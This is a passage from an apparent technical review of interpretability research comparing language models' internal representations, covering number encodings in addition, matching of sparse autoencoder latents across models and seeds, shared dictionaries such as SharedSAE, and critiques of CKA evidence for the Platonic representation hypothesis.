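The LSTM had a stronger period-10 component than the transformer, but its classifier did no better than chance. To see how this can happen, suppose a model stores each number as a single value, the last digit plus B times the number of tens. The differences between the average values for each last digit don't depend on B, so neither does the strength of the period-10 pattern. If B is 0.01, numbers with the same last digit cluster together, and a classifier can separate the clusters. If B is 10, the value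 is the number itself, and the last digits are interleaved. Fu and colleagues prove in general that a periodic component is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read the remainder.

Several ordinary training choices affected the result. The transformer's kappa fell from 0.85 to 0.72 with a different optimizer, while another architecture did slightly better with that optimizer. The LSTM learned separable digits once it had residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. Even so, the team found near-perfect separation for periods of 2, 5 and 10 in existing models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. It is therefore reasonable to expect the same separation in a closed transformer with similar number tokens, though being able to read a digit from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it to add.

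Fu's team also trained transformers only on addition, and the results depended on the tokenizer. When it split numbers of up to nine digits into blocks of three, each output block was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, so the models had to solve modular addition. The classifiers achieved nearly perfect separation with both optimizers. When every number fitted in one token, the models did not have to compute remainders. Their representations varied with the optimizer and seed, and the classifiers stayed near chance. With one optimizer, the model learned to add new pairs under one seed but not the other.

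### A helix or a lookup table

Attribution graphs, which map how learned features influence one another as a model answers a single prompt, suggest a different account of how language models add. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59, one feature represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5. A parallel path estimates that the sum is near 92, and together the two lead to 95. Features like the one for 6 and 9 resemble entries in an addition table, and nothing in the graph looks like a helix.

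Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen attribute the discrepancy at least partly to the tool, in their section of a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups. The features in these graphs come from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's neuron blocks using only a few active features at a time. This training preserves information but not its geometry, so transcoders can "shatter" a smooth shape into separate pieces. Each graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but finding the general rule for x + y requires comparing many prompts.

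A small calculation shows how a helix could produce a lookup-table feature. Suppose a feature reads the last digits of a and b from their period-10 circles, and its input is

cos(36°(a − 6)) + cos(36°(b − 9))

The sum cos(36°(a − 6)) + cos(36°(b − 9)) equals 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. For any other pair of last digits it is at most 1 + cos 36°, or about 1.81. A feature that activates only above 1.9 therefore responds to just one pair of last digits, even though its inputs all come from two circles. A hundred such features would cover every pair, with only one active on any given sum. A feature that followed a whole wave would be active on about half of all sums, so a method that rewards sparse activity will favour the single-pair features.

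The helix method has the opposite bias. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves of chosen periods to many numbers at once, so their method could find smooth periodic structure but would tend to miss other kinds. Some features in the attribution graphs respond to answers that begin with particular digits, which a few such waves cannot describe well. The helix also did worse than a generic nine-dimensional summary of the activations on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. The two accounts overlap, but both are incomplete.

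The conflicting descriptions also come from different models. The detailed helix circuit comes from GPT-J, and the lookup-table example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. To establish that open-weight and closed models add in different ways, researchers would have to apply the same tool to both models and find that the difference remained.

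## Sparse autoencoder features matched across models

Individual neurons rarely have counterparts in another model, even one that differs only by seed, and superposition may be much of the reason. SAEs are meant to undo superposition, so researchers can train one on each model and match latents instead of neurons. This finds more similarity between the models, but the results depend heavily on the SAEs, and even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents.

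### Pairing latents and comparing their geometry

Each latent has a direction in the model's activations and a pattern of activity over text. Researchers can match latents from two SAEs trained on the same model by the cosine similarity of their directions. This doesn't work across models, because the coordinates of one model's residual stream have no fixed relation to those of another's. The number of coordinates can also differ, as Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. Researchers therefore run both models on the same text and pair the latents whose activations correlate most strongly.

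Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used such pairs to test an idea they call analogous feature universality. Two SAEs may not contain identical features, but the latents that do correspond may still be arranged in similar ways, much as two maps of a city can agree about its layout when one of them is upside down. The team compared a layer of one model with a layer of another in four steps:

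1. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate most with its own.
2. Discard doubtful pairs. These include latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents claim the same partner.
3. Put the directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, with partners in the same row.
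4. Score how similar the matrices are with measures that ignore rotation, then shuffle the pairs and score them again.

Two measures compare the matched latents across models. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's matrix of latents to its main directions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their partners in the other. If three latents are 2, 4 and 5 units apart and their partners are 3, 7 and 9 units apart, the distances have the same order, so the RSA score is 1. SVCCA is less strict because it allows each space to stretch.

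| Models and layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat versions, layer 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 11 and Gemma 2 9B layer 21 | 10 to 30% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.30 | not given |

Shuffled pairs scored below 0.01 on both measures in the two Gemma comparisons. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer never matched significantly. Groups of latents for related concepts often matched well too. A group of 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83 between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. But latents for countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs.

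Shuffled pairs are an easy baseline to beat, so a low p-value shows only that the pairing carries some information. Two spaces can pass the test and still be quite different, as the much lower RSA scores suggest. The scores also describe only the pairs that survived the filters, usually about a fifth of them. And because the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, Lan and colleagues compared only closely related models, with each pair coming from the same developer.

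They caution that similar spaces do not imply identical features. In Chughtai's terms, they claim weak universality rather than strong. Latents can also respond to the same text without being arranged alike. Some sets of latents had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

### Disagreement between SAEs of the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose use a strict test for whether two SAEs trained on the same model share a latent. They match the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights, which detect a latent, and once using the decoder weights, which hold its direction. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

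By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a neuron block of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, although both saw the same data in the same order. The larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared the 30% mentioned earlier. Adding more seeds increased the share of matched latents only slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses meaningful features that another run would find.

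The baseline for the overlap between SAEs trained on two different models should therefore be the overlap between SAEs trained on the same model, not 100%. Wang's team included this baseline when they compared a transformer with Mamba.

Even that baseline varies a great deal. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on each layer of Pythia-70M, and their average SVCCA at matching layers was 0.376, lower than the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models. This is probably because they trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia SAEs were trained on about 8 billion. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94. A cross-model score is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline comes from SAEs of the same quality.

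SAEs can also learn similar features because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, which Lan's team used. The shared seed matters most for the team's comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, because SAEs with the same shape and seed would normally start with identical weights. It probably matters less for the comparison between the 2B and 9B models, whose SAEs have different shapes.

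SAEs can differ in what their latents do as well as in which latents they contain. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word, which makes it easy to tell whether two latents correspond. Deleting one usually lowered the model's score for that word. But with SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96 to 98% of the time, while latents from two other families were harder to replace. Such differences appeared even between SAEs for the same base model. The team suspects the training recipe rather than the activation function alone, because changing only that function reversed the difference. If an ablation has different effects in two models, the cause could therefore be different SAE training recipes.

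### Why some latents are unstable

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

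Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones did. This held even though the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to allow for the unstable latents being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Automatic explanations also described the unstable latents much more often in terms of word fragments.

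Some unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same thing, like the rotated neurons described earlier. If each of four latents in one SAE is an equal mix of four perpendicular latents in another, the two sets can span the same space even though no pair across the two SAEs has a cosine similarity above 0.5. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would match none of these latents.

Gerasimov's team found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one SAE spanned nearly the same space as those of another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction in one SAE worked about as well on the others. The team then made artificial data from 80 features pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

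However, the shared space in GPT-2 is large. By the team's measure, unstable latents occupy about 60% of the residual stream's dimensions, and stable ones about 80%. Two random spaces of these sizes would also overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

The design of the SAE also matters. The main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. The table compares this design with three others on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

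| SAE design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK trained for several sizes at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the designs that reconstruct best are the least stable. The team partly avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new SAE built from them. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance.

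More training data makes an SAE's latents more stable, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed the strict matching test was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so an SAE can reproduce a model's activations well long before its individual latents stabilize. In Gerasimov's experiments, which used far more data, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens, compared with 9.8% at 1 billion. The share of stable latents was still rising, but more and more slowly.

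Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for predictors of stability within a single SAE of Pythia-70M. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Activation frequency identified the stable one 61% of the time, and a combination of six statistics did so 87% of the time.

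The team had expected the opposite, because SAEs seemed more likely to learn different directions in a crowded region. To test whether crowding simply makes accidental matches more likely, they randomly rotated one of the SAEs, which destroys real matches but leaves the crowding intact. Crowding then predicted matches no better than chance. Matched latents also responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation near zero. This makes it unlikely that crowded latents match only because some direction in a shared region is always close enough. Gerasimov's account may still hold for the unstable latents, since directions can span relatively few dimensions without any two being close together.

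The six statistics also predicted stability in Pythia-410M almost as well as a classifier trained on that model. On GPT-2 they did worse than chance at first, but fairly well once the team rescaled them to GPT-2's range of values. Researchers could use them to select latents worth comparing across models, but a latent that reappears in every SAE of one model could still be missing from another.

### SAEs trained on random networks

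Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs of trained models, and their latents scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the interpretable latents must come from the text. Two models given the same text could therefore have matching latents even if they had learned nothing in common.

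Stability across seeds distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents reappeared from one seed to the next, although their explanations could still score highly. Instability is therefore a warning sign that can be missed when latents are judged only by their explanations.

Lan and colleagues tested whether the text alone could explain the similarity between models by comparing SAEs of the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs of a randomised copy. If it could, the two should have matched well, but the scores were very low and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. The contrast with trained models is small, however, because the team trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, and with such SAEs only 2 to 4% of pairs passed even between trained models. The control makes it unlikely that the text explains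 all of the similarity, but it could still explain much of the similarity between simple latents for single words.

### One dictionary for four models

Separately trained SAEs differ partly for reasons unrelated to the models, so another approach is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four base models from different developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time, and describes the residual stream about 85% of the way through each model.

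The four models split text into tokens differently, so the team first had to align the tokens. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". An algorithm steps through all four token sequences together. When the current tokens differ, it extends the shortest stretch of text, repeating until all four stretches match. It then records each model's activations at the last token of its stretch, when the model has processed the whole stretch. In 93% of cases, all four models already had the same token. The team collected 4 million aligned positions from educational web pages.

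Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a strength for every latent, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations. A latent can therefore point in a different direction in each model. The models share only the list of latents, so training has to make latent 8,319 mean the same thing in all of them, which it does in three ways.

**Joint selection.** The models vote on which 128 latents to use at each position. If aₘ is the list of strengths from model m, the chosen set is

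I = the 128 largest entries of Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

Dividing by the length ‖aₘ‖ gives each model equal weight. Suppose one model gives two latents strengths of 4 and 1, and another gives them 300 and 400. The raw strengths add up to 304 and 401, so the second latent ranks first because the second model's values are so much larger. After division the totals are 1.57 and 1.04, and the first latent ranks first. Typical activations in the four models differ in size by a factor of up to about a thousand. When the team left out the division in a test run, Gemma had 93% of the weight.

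In cross-reconstruction, each model's strengths must reconstruct its own activations and, after rescaling, those of the other three models. This encourages the encoders to give a latent similar relative strengths in every model.

With model dropout, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four models half of the time. Without dropout, the dictionary would work properly only when all the models were running. In a smaller test run without dropout, the latents Gemma selected alone explained only 16% of the variance in its activations, compared with 73% with dropout.

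The table shows how much variance the finished dictionary explains when each model selects its own latents.

| Model | Separate SAE | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 86.8% | 82.1% |

On average, the shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do. When the team replaced a model's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text almost as well as it did with a separate SAE's. The shared dictionary has as many trainable weights as four separate SAEs, but it would reduce labelling work because a description of a latent in one model could be reused for the others.

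With the shared dictionary, the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models was 0.785. When the team trained separate SAEs and matched them afterwards, it was 0.428. As a baseline, the team also matched two SAEs of Qwen3 that differed only by seed, which gave 0.77. About 40% of the separate SAEs' shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore arises even within one model, and the other 60% appears only between models. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, changing the model lowered the correlation much less, but those two models had the same training data and tokenizer.

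### How much agreement training creates

Training rewards agreement between the models, so a high correlation in the shared dictionary is weaker evidence than the same correlation between separate SAEs. When the four models selected latents jointly, Ognev and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.94 for SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, and 0.90 for their own method. When each model selected latents separately, SPARC's median fell to zero. Its models still agreed on about 7,600 frequently used latents, but joint selection had hidden their disagreement on the rest.

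The team also retrained a smaller version of SharedSAE without the reward for cross-reconstruction. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a latent's 50 strongest positions shared by all the models fell from 20 to 10, so the reward increases agreement. The 0.70 correlation still reflects some training pressure, because training still combined the models' votes.

Several other measurements help to separate real agreement from agreement by construction.

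| Measurement | SharedSAE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that all four models select for a token, out of 128 | 59 | about 3 by chance |
| Positions two models share among a latent's 50 strongest | 31.5 | 13.5 for separate SAEs matched afterwards |
| Variance in one model explained from another model's activations | 72.6% | 61.0% with a plain linear map |
| Similar arrangement of directions, SVCCA | 0.34 | 0.17 for shuffled pairs |
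| Similar arrangement of directions, RSA | 0.31 | 0.00 for shuffled pairs |

In the top two rows, each model selects its own latents on text outside the training set, so the overlap cannot come from selecting latents jointly. But training made the encoders agree more, and this could still contribute to the overlap. The linear map uses no latents and explains 61% of the variance, which shows that the models share much of the same information before any dictionary is trained.

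The arrangement of directions is the measurement that training influences least, since the objective doesn't require two latents to be equally far apart in different models. The arrangements are still similar across models, but the agreement is much weaker than on the other measurements. The RSA score is higher than those Lan's team found between Gemma models, although the two studies used different sets of latents.

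Ognev's team also checked 66 latents that seemed to belong to only one model. The selection rule itself could create such cases, since a latent might be active in another model without making the top 128, so the team examined the raw encoder strengths with no selection. Of these latents, 41 responded in other models too, and 24 responded in only one. Those 24 are 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of them belong to Gemma. This count may understate how many features are specific to one model, because training favors latents that help all four models over those that help only one, and the dictionary may therefore leave out some single-model features. Consistent with this, separate SAEs explain slightly more variance in every model.

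The encoders may also pick up information that a model holds but does not use, a weakness Grant identified in model stitching. The evidence on use is weaker than the correlations. For each labelled latent, the team scored how well it captured a concept in the input and how well it promoted that concept in the output. Across models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. In the examples the team tested, strengthening the same latent pushed all the models towards the same concept, but the effects were not identical. The team concludes that the models' functional agreement is only partial.

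Descriptions of latents are a useful test because they played no part in training. The team had a language model label 100 latents and kept the 17% of labels that were clear for at least one model. These labels averaged 0.85 on a 0-to-1 clarity scale across all four models. Clear labels therefore transfer well, but most latents did not get one. Agreement was about the same on Wikipedia as on the web pages used for training, so it does not depend on those pages.

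These checks do not fully answer the objection from random networks, because trained models given the same sentence will all encode its words. Training a shared dictionary on random networks would show how much agreement the text alone can produce.

### Attaching a new model

A shared dictionary would be of little use if every new model required retraining it. Ognev and colleagues instead freeze the original encoders and decoders and train only an encoder and decoder for the newcomer. The procedure has three steps:

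1. Split the stored text with the new model's tokenizer and fit its tokens to the existing stretches of text.
2. Let the original models vote on the latents at each position, and train the new encoder and decoder to reconstruct the new model's activations from those latents.
3. Half of the time, let the new model select the latents alone, so that it can later work without the others.

To test this, the team trained dictionaries on three of the four models and then attached the fourth. On average, the attached model kept 97.9% of the variance that its own SAE explained, and its correlations with the others were as high as if it had been included from the start. The team then attached three more models that were not used in the original training.

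| Attached model | How it differs from the original four | Variance kept, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | uses a different kind of attention in three of every four blocks | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | has had post-training | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | comes from another developer | 101.0% |

The third step matters. Without it, Qwen3.5 kept only 43% when it had to select latents alone.

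Attaching a new model is a stronger test than the original training in one respect: the existing latents cannot change to fit it. The latents also already had labels, and for six that the team examined closely, the attached models responded to the same passages as the original four. But the new encoder is still trained on which latents the original models activate, so part of the agreement again comes from training. The test shows that the new model's activations contain the information needed to tell when each latent should be active. Attaching a model also requires access to its activations, so outsiders could not attach a closed model.

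All the models in these experiments have about 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the text was English. The team tried one other depth, about halfway through the models. At that depth, an early version of the dictionary was somewhat better at reconstructing one model's activations from another's, so the results also depend on the layer.

### Searching for differences

Researchers have more often used shared dictionaries to study how two models differ. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one set of latents for several sets of activations and gives each latent a separate vector for each set. If a latent's vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the latent probably describes something specific to the first. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a model with a later version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to models from different families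 to find differences between them. SharedSAE's text alignment extends their algorithm from two models to any number.

Because SharedSAE is trained for agreement, it can make models look more alike than they are. Searching for differences in too little text can have the opposite effect. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 SharedSAE latents appeared to be regularly used by only one model. When Ognev's team extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 305 of those latents still appeared to be regularly used by just one model. Another 497 proved to be shared, and most of the rest were too rare to classify.

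## Sixteen language models compared on the same reasoning problems

Matching latents compares two models feature by feature. Researchers can also compare whole representations by checking whether two models place the same inputs close together. Usama and Chang (2026) did this for 16 language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* and found that the models' representations were most similar on problems that most of the models got wrong. They present this as a limit on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the best-known claim that models are becoming more similar internally.

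### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and even types of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should end up representing that world in the same way.

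Huh's team give three reasons why more capable models should converge. The more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations can support all of them. If one best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to get close to it. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the team expect this tendency to strengthen with size, which would keep large models from using their spare capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

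Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised case of networks that learn by predicting which observations tend to occur close together. In this case, the similarity a network assigns to two observations depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Images and text would then produce the same similarities if every image and sentence fully captured the event behind it, but the paper acknowledges that real ones do not.

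Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of the ten that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better, but the highest score was only 0.16. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. When they first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same type of data.

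### The challenge from larger datasets

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with 15 million candidate images instead of 1,024, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They argue that two models can agree on a small set because it offers few alternatives. If the set contains only a few cars, both models will pick those as neighbours of a car. Among millions of images, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same make.

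When Koepke's team set the number of neighbours to 1% of the dataset's size, the score stayed stable as the dataset grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer aligned better with vision models.

The control comparisons, which are more relevant to this report, paired models trained on the same type of data. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Six language models from several families also agreed on fine detail, ranking the similarities between descriptions of images within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The collapse is therefore evidence against convergence between vision and language, but it gives no reason to think that two language models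 represent text differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that scale causes at least part of the collapse. In a larger dataset, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the original image, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. Koepke's team agree that the test becomes finer as the dataset grows, and disagree only in that they don't think models that fail the finer test can count as converging on one representation.

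Captions cause a separate problem because each describes only part of a scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions for each scene to estimate how much this lowers CKA. With single captions of video clips, a small sentence encoder matched the vision model better than every 7-billion-parameter language model did, but it fell behind the Pythia models after Kutlu corrected for the missing information. A ranking of models by similarity can therefore depend on how the models handle incomplete descriptions.

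### How model size inflates CKA

The dispute also covers CKA itself. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models get higher scores without being more alike. The first is width. Suppose two unrelated models each have d independent activations of equal variance, and an experimenter compares them on n inputs. The standard CKA formula then gives about

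d / (n + d)

For models with nothing in common, the baseline with 4,096 activations is 0.95 on 200 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the baseline. If only 50 directions mattered, all equally, it would be 0.20 on 200 inputs.

The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 40-layer models have 1,600 layer pairs, so the best match can score high by chance.

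Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling one model's inputs so that the pairs no longer correspond, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After this correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. Shi and colleagues object that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with language model size. It therefore remains unclear whether models converge in their overall arrangement of inputs.

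### Hard and easy problems

Usama and Chang studied chat models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most results come from the 14 smaller models, which have up to 14 billion. Each model answered 800 questions, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (commonsense). They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer, and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of the smaller models.

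A problem counted as hard if at most 4 of the 14 models solved it and as easy if at least 10 did. If models converge by representing reality correctly, they should be most alike on the easy problems. The table shows that the opposite was true except in mathematics.

| Comparison | CKA, hard problems | CKA, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| With Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.901 | 0.839 |
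| Four base models, without chat training | 0.962 | 0.827 |
| Mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

For the base models, a problem is hard if none of the four solved it and easy if all of them did. Across the four benchmarks, the overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584).

The width effect probably does not explain the gap. The hard group contains 201 problems and the easy group 224, so the effect should raise both scores by similar amounts. Among the base models, the hard group was larger, which should have lowered its score.

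The mix of benchmarks is a more serious concern. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 in commonsense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when Usama and Chang pooled all the problems. Pooling can raise CKA because every model represents mathematics problems differently from commonsense ones. The effect may be larger in one group if the hard and easy groups contain different mixes of benchmarks. The evidence that models agree most on the problems they fail therefore comes mainly from the science and misconceptions benchmarks.

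Problems may also count as "hard" partly because a model gave its answer in the wrong format. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 51.0%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 55.0%, which is unlikely if the scores reflect reasoning ability.

Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is different because few methods give the right answer, so successful models have to use similar ones. They say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs independent testing. For the other benchmarks, they suggest that models spread their attention more evenly when problems are hard, which makes their activations more alike. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of about −0.4 to −0.5 between the spread and the number of models that succeeded. Attention can also spread further in a longer prompt, so prompt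 length could explain some of this correlation.

### Before and after the decision point

Usama and Chang next divided each model's layers at the "decision point", the first layer at which a simple classifier, or probe, can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models read problems similarly but produce answers differently. If so, findings about how one model processes its input should carry over to other models, but findings about its reasoning in later layers should not.

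The numbers do not support such a sharp boundary. The probe shows where information about success becomes readable, which may not be where the model chooses its answer. Both scores also come from the last token of the prompt, so they leave out the text a model writes while solving a problem, where much of its reasoning may take place. Late layers prepare the next token, so they could differ between models just because one starts its answer with a letter and another with a sentence.

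Another analysis in the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. This is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point, and Usama and Chang do not explain the difference.

### Whether the models use what they share

Usama and Chang also ran a causal test, which has three steps:

1. Train a probe on one model's activations to predict which problems that model gets right.
2. Apply the probe to another model's activations to predict which problems the second model gets right.
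3. Remove the directions the probe relies on from a model's activations, and count how many of its answers change.

The probe was right 66% of the time on other models. Removing its directions changed 1.5% of answers in the first version of the test and 5.5% in a larger one. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

The probe's 66% accuracy is only about three percentage points higher than the 62.9% achieved, on average across the 14 models, by always guessing each model's more common outcome. This guess requires no activations. For example, if a model solves 70.9% of the problems, always predicting success is right 70.9% of the time. The probe could gain the extra three points by detecting which benchmark a question comes from, if models do better on some benchmarks than on others. The paper also does not explain how a probe trained on one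 model can read another whose activations have a different number of coordinates.

The first removal test used only the five problems that all 14 models solved. If every model took part, the test produced 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. The larger test covered eight models with 60 to 100 problems each, and 3% to 7% of answers changed. Usama and Chang report no comparison with removing random directions, so it is unclear whether even 5.5% is more than general damage would cause. Other directions may also carry the same information, much as backup heads do in GPT-2.

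They also removed single attention heads, which changed up to 63% of answers in one model. They attribute the differences between models to attention design, reporting larger effects under ordinary multi-head attention than under grouped-query attention. But this comparison is unreliable because they list Qwen 2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, as an ordinary multi-head model.

Even a perfect version of the test would not show whether the models reason alike. The probe detects signs that a model will succeed, but the model may not use those signs to choose its answer, so removing them would not necessarily change the answer. The models could still share and use much other information about the question. Grant's transplants between models would be a more direct test.

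### Untrained networks with higher scores

Usama and Chang also compared versions of the models with random weights. These scored 0.864 on CKA, while the trained models scored 0.612. The trained models' score is lower than those for hard and easy problems, probably because it averages over different layers.

The width effect could account for much of the 0.864, since the models have thousands of activations and the team used only 800 problems. But it cannot explain why untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours than trained ones. Their overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435 after training and about 0.006 expected for unrelated models.

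A likely reason is that untrained networks preserve similarities already present in the text. With random weights, attention spreads fairly evenly over the prompt, so the activations at the last token are roughly a blend of all the words. Prompts that share many words will therefore have similar activations in almost any network. Heap's results with SAEs raise the same concern.

A CKA of 0.875 between two trained models is therefore not evidence that they learned the same thing. To support that claim, a study would need to show that trained models score higher than both untrained models and a shuffled-input baseline, on the same problems and layers. Usama and Chang's trained models did not score higher than untrained ones.

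Usama and Chang infer that training makes models' representations less similar. This may be true of how models arrange inputs overall, but trained models could still share learned features that untrained ones lack. If training replaced similarities based on common words with similarities based on meaning, and also gave each model some quirks of its own, the models would share more learned structure but have a lower CKA. Comparing features can reveal this kind of change, as when Lan's team found almost no match between a trained Pythia model and a randomised copy.

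### Similar representations with different functions

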